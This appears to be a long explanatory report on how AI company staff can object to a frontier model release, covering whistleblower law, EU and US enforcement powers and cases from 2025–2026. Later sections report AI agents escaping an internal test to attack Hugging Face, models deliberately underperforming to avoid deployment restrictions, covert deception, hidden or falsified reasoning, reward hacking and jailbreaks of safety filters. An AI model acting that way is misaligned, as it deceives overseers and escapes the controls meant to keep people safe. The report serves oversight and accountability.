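| California | Yes | Covered employees only, for catastrophic risks | Generally no |
| New York | Yes | Yes, usually after trying the employer | Yes |
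| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether the law treats them as an employee |
| US federal law | No general protection | No general protection | No general protection |
| European Union | Yes | No, unless another law covers it | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if a legal obligation applies | Yes, if harm is likely | Some |

### Whether to report internally first

The case for caution about internal reporting rests partly on two SEC figures that AIWI cites, 75% for successful whistleblowers and 95% for documented retaliation cases. The 75% figure, which AIWI dates to 2021, appears to come from the SEC whistleblower office's annual report for that year. Of the award recipients in that report who were current or former employees of the company they reported, more than three-quarters had either raised the matter internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew about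 it, so some may never have reported it internally.

AIWI attributes the 95% figure to retaliation cases that the SEC documented, but doesn't state the years or the number of cases. Without that number, the 95% deserves less weight than the 75%. AIWI says the figure led the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group headed by a lawyer for SEC whistleblowers, to urge caution about internal channels.

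The two percentages can be combined to estimate the risk of retaliation only if they describe the same group of people. The 75% is about employees who won awards, a small group whose information led to large penalties. If 75% of all reporters had gone to their company first, and 95% of those who suffered retaliation had too, the risk for people who report internally first would be (0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25), or about 6.3 times the risk for everyone else.

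If 95% of everyone who reports such a problem tell their company first, the ratio is exactly 1, and reporting internally adds no risk. If 98% do, the ratio falls to about 0.39, and internal reporting would look safer. The true share is unknown, partly because employees who get a satisfactory answer from their company may never contact the SEC. The engineer therefore can't use these figures to work out how much risk an internal report would add.

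Employees have a firmer legal reason to contact the SEC early if their concern is about securities. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, an executive, after he reported suspected violations of securities law to senior managers but before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports, but mainly at public companies, and an employee has only 180 days to file a complaint about retaliation. Someone at a private AI company who believes it has misled investors should therefore consider reporting to the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time.

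The ruling doesn't affect SB 53, which protects covered employees as soon as they report to a manager. It makes sense for the engineer to object internally first, because only the company can run 299 new attacks before 16 March. If the company gives no useful answer by 12 March, the engineer can report to the Attorney General while continuing to press the company. If the engineer had instead found that a manager was deleting failed test runs, it would be better to go to a government first, because an internal report might give the manager time to delete the rest.

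### Confidentiality agreements and legal advice

Under SB 53, a developer can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, notes that this prevents companies from getting around the law with broad non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements. SEC rules similarly bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

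The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So the engineer could show a lawyer the test results behind a misleading 1% claim. The protection is less certain if the objection is about a danger that breaks no law.

None of these rules lets the engineer send the results to a journalist or post them online. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

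An engineer would benefit from seeing an independent lawyer before first reporting to a government, or earlier if they expect retaliation. The lawyer can check whether the engineer is a covered employee and which deadlines apply, and can advise on whether to report the problem as a breach or a danger and which documents the engineer may copy. Taking files that the report doesn't need could give the company a reason to discipline the engineer, because SB 53 still allows discipline for unrelated misconduct.

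## What a government body can do with an objection

The engineer who reports the 1% claim to a government on 12 March wants someone to make the company repeat its tests or postpone the 20 March launch. Few of the bodies that might receive the report can require either.

### The possible responses

The table lists what a government body can do, from the weakest response to the strongest.

| Response | Who can give it, and on what basis | What it requires | Does the objector get an answer? |
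|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Any body; California's Office of Emergency Services can choose not to review a report from the public | Nothing | No |
| Acknowledgement | National authorities in the EU, under the Whistleblower Directive | A report of a breach | Yes, normally within seven days |
| Referral | California's Attorney General, through the whistleblower hotline | A problem that another agency handles | No guarantee |
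| Reasoned rejection | National authorities in the EU, under the directive | An assessment of the report | Yes, with reasons |
| Informal questions | Any body, without special powers | A concern worth asking about | No guarantee |
| Binding information request | The European Commission, under Article 91 of the AI Act; attorneys general, by subpoena | A purpose within the body's powers | No guarantee |
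| Independent test | The EU's AI Office, under Article 92; American and British institutes, by agreement | For the AI Office, inadequate information or a possible systemic risk | No guarantee |
| Negotiated change | Any body; the Commission can make some promises binding under Article 93 | The company's consent | Only if someone publishes the terms |
| Formal investigation | The Commission, attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, congressional committees | Usually a suspected breach of the law | No guarantee |
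| Penalty | The Commission, under Article 101; California's Attorney General, through a court | Proof of a breach | No personal reply, though court cases are normally public |
| Order to restrict or withdraw the model | The Commission, under Article 93; the US Commerce Department, probably under export control law | In the EU, a measure that is necessary and appropriate; in the US, a national security concern | No guarantee |

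The EU directive gives the clearest right to an answer. National authorities have three months, or six in justified cases, to tell the person who made the report what they have done about it and why. But the AI Office is an EU body, so those deadlines may not apply to reports made through its whistleblower channel.

What California can do depends partly on what the engineer alleges. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule may therefore be fully protected against retaliation and still find that nobody can act on the report. This is another reason to report the 1% claim as a misleading statement if the company publishes it.

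### The EU's powers, step by step

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its enforcement powers usually build on one another, starting with the power to request documents.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge its compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, identify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. In the invented case, the Commission could ask for the safeguards report, the logs of the 100 attacks and any figures on account bans. It could see from the logs alone that the attacks came from ten templates, and so check the engineer's main point without running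 a test.

If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The developer may have to provide access through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model, or by other means, including source code. With that access, the experts could run the 299 independent attacks the company refused to run.

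Before August, the Commission could get access to models only if companies agreed to give it. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model. The Commission can now legally demand access, but it still needs the staff and secure computers to use that power. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news report, said the Commission was still building its own secure test environments.

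Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that refuses one can be fined. A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The 1% claim would be much more likely to lead to a corrected figure and a larger test than to a recall.

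Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches its main duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out an Article 93 measure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response, so it can't impose a fine quickly.

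### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler may be more reliable on this point because he represents model developers in their dealings with the AI Office and quotes the title of the requests.

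That title, "Simple request for information", leaves it unclear whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, for some AI systems, as opposed to models, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which companies may ignore, from requests made by formal decision. Mondaq treats the Article 91 requests to model developers as binding, so a developer that ignored one because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

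The European Commission sent requests about copyright and summaries of training data to more than 30 companies, and a separate set about safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying a report by Euractiv, described questions about how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model and how they monitor its use after release. The Commission also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and how they follow up on their safety recommendations. An evaluator whose advice a company had ignored would therefore have evidence on something the Commission is already examining.

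The Commission then raised the possibility of stronger measures at a briefing on 11 September. When a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

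A month later, the Commission was still reading the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests don't mean that any company broke the law, and the Commission doesn't seem to have announced any evaluation, fine or restriction by early December.

### California's penalties

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but the state has no powers like those in Article 92 or 93. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Critics alleged that OpenAI failed to follow its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

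Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so the engineer can't sue if the state does nothing. The Attorney General can use general investigative powers to subpoena documents and witnesses, but has to prove the violation in court. The engineer's dated objection would be useful evidence.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can count as a large developer. The same company could face a fine of €15 million in the EU. A court might count several misleading statements as separate violations, but one wrong figure in a system card would probably be a single violation. The company may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the penalty.

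SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General postpone a launch. The Attorney General might ask a judge for an order under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. But the judge would have to act before 20 March, and the violation may not happen until the company publishes the figure. According to LawAI, the Office of Emergency Services also lacks clear powers to make companies change what they do. The person who made the report may never learn the result, because the Attorney General's annual reports will contain only anonymous, aggregated information.

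California is still working out how to apply its AI law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the state's choices will also affect how other governments regulate AI. New York's attorney general will be able to seek civil penalties once the RAISE Act takes effect, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three requires a developer to get state approval before a release.

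### Institutes that test by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) reported that the three companies had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI access to their models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments. But the agreements were voluntary, and Congress had not passed a law giving the center permanent legal standing.

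If the engineer wrote to CAISI, its staff could ask the company to let them attack the biology filter. They would have the expertise to judge the results, but they couldn't make the company agree to the test or wait for the results before release. They also work for an administration that can replace their leadership quickly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

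The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a second voluntary arrangement, under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It defines the models it covers by their cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers have to consider an objection from a company's own staff.

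The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some models that the EU couldn't get, including Mythos, but no British law on frontier models lets it demand access or stop a release. Its influence comes mainly from its findings. In June, its red team lead, Xander Davies, announced that his colleagues had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours of getting access and got it to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps using software tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the finding as possible background to an American order against the model, though it was unclear whether one had prompted the other.

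### The order against Fable 5

That order is the strongest government response to a technical finding about a frontier model so far. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

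On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable or Mythos to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic saying that the department's letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern.

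The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department often uses such letters for semiconductor exports, but had never used one so broadly. If this analysis is right, a failing biology filter would fit the law at least as well as a cybersecurity weakness did. But export controls restrict access by foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that is also dangerous when Americans use it.

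Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed what it showed. In its own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the Amazon finding was correct but little evidence that Fable 5 had made attackers more capable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government didn't publish its own analysis, so outsiders can't compare the two.

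The dispute ended in a negotiated change. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. CAISI staff tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Under the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic does not comply.

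Good technical evidence won't necessarily produce an order like this. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and some experts suspected it was singling the company out. The Amazon researchers also had an advantage that an engineer wouldn't have, because their employer was an Anthropic partner and helped review the evidence.

Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores four things:

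- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find it.

An objector can use these questions before the companies agree on a standard. If the Amazon report had compared Fable 5 with weaker models, officials would have had an answer to Anthropic's main reply from the start.

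### Inquiries after the Hugging Face breach

Other official responses in 2026 were slower and less specific. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the breach in which its agents attacked Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve documents and to protect from retaliation any staff who report harmful or unlawful conduct. They also asked it to stop certain tests of its models' hacking abilities until it could show that it could run them safely.

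If OpenAI refused to comply with the letter, the attorneys general would have to sue, because the letter was not a court order. They cited possible breaches of consumer protection and data privacy laws. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, did not sign the letter.

The documents to preserve include any concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing. If an OpenAI employee had warned in writing that the test environment was insecure and reviewers had closed the case, that warning would be covered. Employees therefore have good reason to put an objection in writing even if they expect the company to reject it, because investigators can later use it to establish what the company knew.

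In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office described OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, but the agents had escaped from an internal test. An investigator who confuses a release with an escape may ask for the wrong documents, so someone reporting to a government should specify which decision they mean.

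The Federal Trade Commission enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which could include a misleading claim about a filter. It can compel companies to produce documents. In September, a commission official confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses but can't fine a company or block a launch.

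The attorneys general and Hawley were responding to a past incident. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so what prompted it is less clear. None of the three actions is known to have begun with an objection to a planned release.

### Which responses can arrive in time

The engineer who files on 12 March has eight days before the launch. The examples from 2026 show roughly what a government can do in that time.

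| Response | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test | AISI's attacks on Fable 5 | Hours for the first bypass, two more days to extend it |
| Order to restrict a model | The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 | Three days after the launch |
| Negotiated change | Anthropic's new filter and the end of the restrictions | 18 days after the order |
| Information request | The Commission's first requests | Replies still under review after six or seven weeks |
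| Reasoned answer | National authorities under the EU directive | Up to three months, or six in justified cases |

An independent test is the response most likely to help the engineer, because it is fast and would answer the question in the objection. But AISI's testers could work quickly only because they already had access to the model. If the institute and the company had to negotiate access after 12 March, the company would probably launch the model before they reached an agreement. An engineer whose company already works with a government tester should therefore consider contacting the tester as soon as the internal discussion stalls, once a lawyer has confirmed that the law protects the disclosure.

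The order against Fable 5 was also quick, but it came after the model was in use, and it cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Information requests and penalties are better suited to correcting a company's conduct before its next release than to stopping the current one.

Governments can also change a release simply by asking. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request and delayed the full public launch. The company objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A company can refuse, as Anthropic's chief executive reportedly did when officials asked him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

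## What happened to objections raised in 2025 and 2026

When Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, the US government responded with an order and Anthropic shut the model off. The objections described here had no such visible effect. Outsiders accused OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their own safety frameworks, an engineer sued xAI over his dismissal, and employees of two companies told a reporter they feared their employers' newest models. The cases differ mainly in how specific the objection was and how much of the evidence other people can check.

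### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described the release as the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of the safeguards the framework requires at that level.

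Midas said OpenAI was missing safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. Such a model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The complaint wasn't about OpenAI's safeguards against customers who misuse the model for hacking. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that Midas also claimed SB 53 had made the framework's promises legally binding.

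Midas made the allegation publicly and based it on documents OpenAI had published, so anyone could check it.

OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance" with frontier safety laws, including SB 53. It said Midas had misinterpreted the framework, but also called the framework's wording ambiguous. The system card already contained a note about this, so OpenAI had noticed the problem before Midas complained.

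### What the framework's wording required

The system card repeats the framework's definition of High cyber capability. A model has High capability if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The definition has no separate condition about how long the model can work alone.

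In its note, OpenAI conceded that the framework "could give the impression" of requiring safeguards for any internal deployment of a model classified as High in cybersecurity. It had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so didn't need the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied on X that he had read the relevant documents and saw no ambiguity.

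OpenAI's reading makes sense as safety policy. The system card describes the danger as a model that tries to copy itself outside the company or sabotage research. Hacking skill would help with either, but a model that can't pursue a plan for long would probably fail anyway.

It is less convincing as an account of what the rule already said, because OpenAI published the extra condition on the day of the release, in the document that justified the release. OpenAI also had time to fix the wording before then. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI also linked the recent gains to models that could work alone for longer.

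On OpenAI's reading, the condition for a mandatory safeguard also depends on long-range autonomy, a capability for which the company had no settled measure or agreed threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that introduced the current categories, lists long-range autonomy as a research category, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

### Testing both readings

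If Midas read the framework correctly, OpenAI almost certainly failed to comply with it. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged in the system card that this couldn't prevent harm in the way an adequate Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require. That OpenAI had labelled the model High only as a precaution, without definitive evidence, would be a weak defence, because the card says that treating the model as High activated "the associated safeguards".

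If OpenAI read the framework correctly, the dispute turns on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The system card has evidence on both sides.

| Finding in the system card | Bearing on long-range autonomy |
|---|---|
| The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. | Suggests more autonomy, though one success in 16 attempts counted as completing a scenario. |
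| The US testing centre CAISI saw it produce new results after at least 50 million tokens (fragments of text) and tens of hours of analysis. | Suggests that it can make progress over long periods, at least on cyber tasks. |
| It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. | Suggests that it still struggled to plan and adapt. |
| It did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at diagnosing research problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day. | Suggests no improvement on difficult research work. |

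OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Midas added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for suspicion, but a model can lead a ranking without being autonomous enough to carry out a long, covert attack. There was also no threshold, so this evidence cannot show that the model had crossed one.

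A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI needed the proxies because, as it acknowledged in the system card, it had no robust tests of this ability.

OpenAI used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because no evidence had shown that it had this capability. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. The framework may not require that caution for a research category, but the argument for caution is the same in both cases.

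Apollo Research's tests of the model support the same conclusion. Apollo scored it at 0.88 out of 1 on tasks that involved sabotaging machine learning work, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI had made such an argument for omitting the safeguards. However, the tasks were short and testers had told the model to commit the sabotage, so the score is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted over several days.

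Midas's reading fits the rule's wording better. There is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI broke its own rule as written, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in this way. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency towards misalignment, and Apollo found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. Apollo also recorded the model deliberately underperforming on knowledge tests, sometimes reasoning that this would help it avoid deployment restrictions.

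It also matters which release decision the objection addressed. OpenAI's note concerns use by its own staff, who had the model before the public launch, so postponing the launch would not have added safeguards for that use. To reduce that risk, an objector would have had to ask OpenAI to restrict the model internally, which would be much harder to request from outside the company.

### The evidence on misuse

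The system card has firmer numbers on the safeguards against hackers. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. Of their 21 submissions, six worked on all six test requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, its method succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

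OpenAI decided not to block the launch over the six jailbreaks and promised to fix them. The testers had attacked only one component, a monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI argued that it could still detect users who got past the monitor and restrict their accounts. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk.

As in the invented biology filter example, an objector could have asked how quickly OpenAI restricts the account of someone who keeps attempting attacks. But OpenAI had disclosed the successful attacks and released the model anyway, so much of the remaining disagreement would have been about how much risk to accept.

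### What California and OpenAI did next

A representative of the California Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over the release is publicly known, though the office could have looked into the allegation and closed the matter privately.

A prosecutor would first have had to show that SB 53 made OpenAI's Preparedness Framework binding, not just its separate Frontier Governance Framework. The Attorney General could instead have argued that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, but OpenAI had disclosed its interpretation in the system card, which would have helped it claim good faith.

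There is no sign that the allegation affected the model's availability, but OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions of the framework. Six months later, OpenAI was still preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then it had more pressing reasons to rewrite the framework, so even a corrected passage would be weak evidence that Midas's complaint had prompted the change.

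The most pressing reason was the Hugging Face breach in July. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, argued that the models involved seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards in place before going further.

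The breach makes the critics' concern about internal use look well founded, but it doesn't show that they were right about GPT-5.3-Codex. It happened during a test of hacking ability, not everyday work by staff, and involved other models. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the state attorneys general blamed OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The safeguards Midas had asked about might have helped, but better isolation would have addressed the problem more directly.

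### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar allegation in April 2026. It had decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in the model's capabilities, and instead gave it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that some partners had received the model weeks before Anthropic published the risk analysis that its Responsible Scaling Policy required.

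Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff got access to the model. Under that version, when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic published one on 7 April, when it announced the model, but it said in the announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

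The allegation is correct if giving the model to any outside organisation counts as public deployment. Someone replying to the post thought the term more naturally meant release to members of the public. Mythos Preview wasn't available to the public, so on that reading Anthropic had no deadline to meet.

The best evidence for the allegation is Anthropic's own system card. In explaining its decisions on 7 April, the company cited the rule about public deployment and said that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in its last Risk Report. It therefore seems to have treated a release to selected organisations as public. If so, the earlier release to a smaller group, which included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would seem to count as public too.

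The same reply suggested an innocent explanation, that Anthropic might have drafted the passage when it still planned a general release, or copied it from an earlier card. But if "publicly" excludes every limited release, the rule doesn't cover Anthropic's situation, in which a few companies with enormous reach had a model that Anthropic considered too capable for everyone else. The allegation is probably right, though Anthropic has a reasonable defence because "publicly" is undefined.

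The post also examined a rule about internal use, which gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion after determining that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. If Anthropic had determined this on 24 February, the deadline would have fallen in late March. But the rule didn't specify when Anthropic had to make the determination, so delaying the assessment would also have delayed the deadline.

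Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Whether this met the condition depends on whether "significant" describes the total risk or the increase. The post quotes an analysis in which Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that, on the most natural reading, the rule covered the model. The post's writer found several of the AI's arguments weak and considered the question unsettled.

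Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the post publicly, and no official inquiry is known. The objection couldn't have changed the original release, because Anthropic had already published the missing discussion when the post appeared. The post conceded that these details mattered little for catastrophic risk, except as evidence of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist. This makes the argument more credible, because it doesn't treat a late document as proof that the model is dangerous.

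Anthropic has since rewritten part of the policy. It described version 3.3, from May 2026, as refining its approach to updates on individual models between Risk Reports, but didn't mention the Mythos dispute. In version 3.4, the rule on internal models applies when their risks "significantly exceed" those Anthropic has already analysed in public, which makes it clear that the rule depends on the increase in risk. The rule on outside releases still uses the term "publicly deploy" without defining it there, and the 30 days still start whenever Anthropic makes its determination, so the same argument could arise over the next limited release.

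### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Employees can see evidence that Midas and the LessWrong critic could not, but they may risk more by raising a concern. Devin Kim worked on post-training for xAI's chatbot Grok, shaping the model's behaviour after its initial training. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to prioritise safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety.

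Kim sued in a California state court. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reported that the suit also names SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Among other risks, he had warned that Grok could spread discrimination and information related to weapons of mass destruction. The American Bazaar reported that he claims he became a target within the company because he tried to strengthen the safeguards.

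These are allegations in a complaint, and the timing of the dismissal doesn't prove its cause. The most useful evidence would be any written warnings Kim sent his supervisors, their replies, and when xAI first considered firing him. A court could compare the dates of the warnings with the company's explanation.

The law may help him less than it would help someone in the same position today, because he lost his job about four months before SB 53 took effect. California's older Labor Code covers reports of lawbreaking, but a complaint that a company gives safety too little priority doesn't necessarily allege that the company broke the law.

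Press accounts of the complaint don't connect Kim's warnings to a decision about a particular version of Grok, so it is unclear which release the warnings could have changed. Bloomberg noted that the lawsuit followed a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. The uproar supports Kim's general claim that Grok's safeguards were weak, but doesn't confirm his warnings about weapons or discrimination.

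Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Few dismissed engineers are as well placed to pursue a public dispute, so some similar cases may never reach a court or a newspaper.

### Alarm among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills about debates within and around Anthropic and OpenAI over the companies' unreleased models. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

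Their concerns had a technical basis. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards during reinforcement learning, including by bypassing safeguards. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior, but sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. If so, a safety case that relies on this monitoring is weaker than it looks.

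Outsiders can't check the evidence because the sources were anonymous and the public account doesn't identify the models, the monitoring results or the safety claims those results contradict. More than two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees, but their number doesn't show how common the view is among the companies' thousands of staff.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. It also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That argument is a good reply to employees who only want public releases cancelled, because staff would keep using the models, which would have access to the company's systems, but it doesn't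 answer those who want training to stop.

Neither company attributed its measures to staff objections. Some employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, which suggests that these employees did not think executives were listening to their warnings.

### When OpenAI stopped itself

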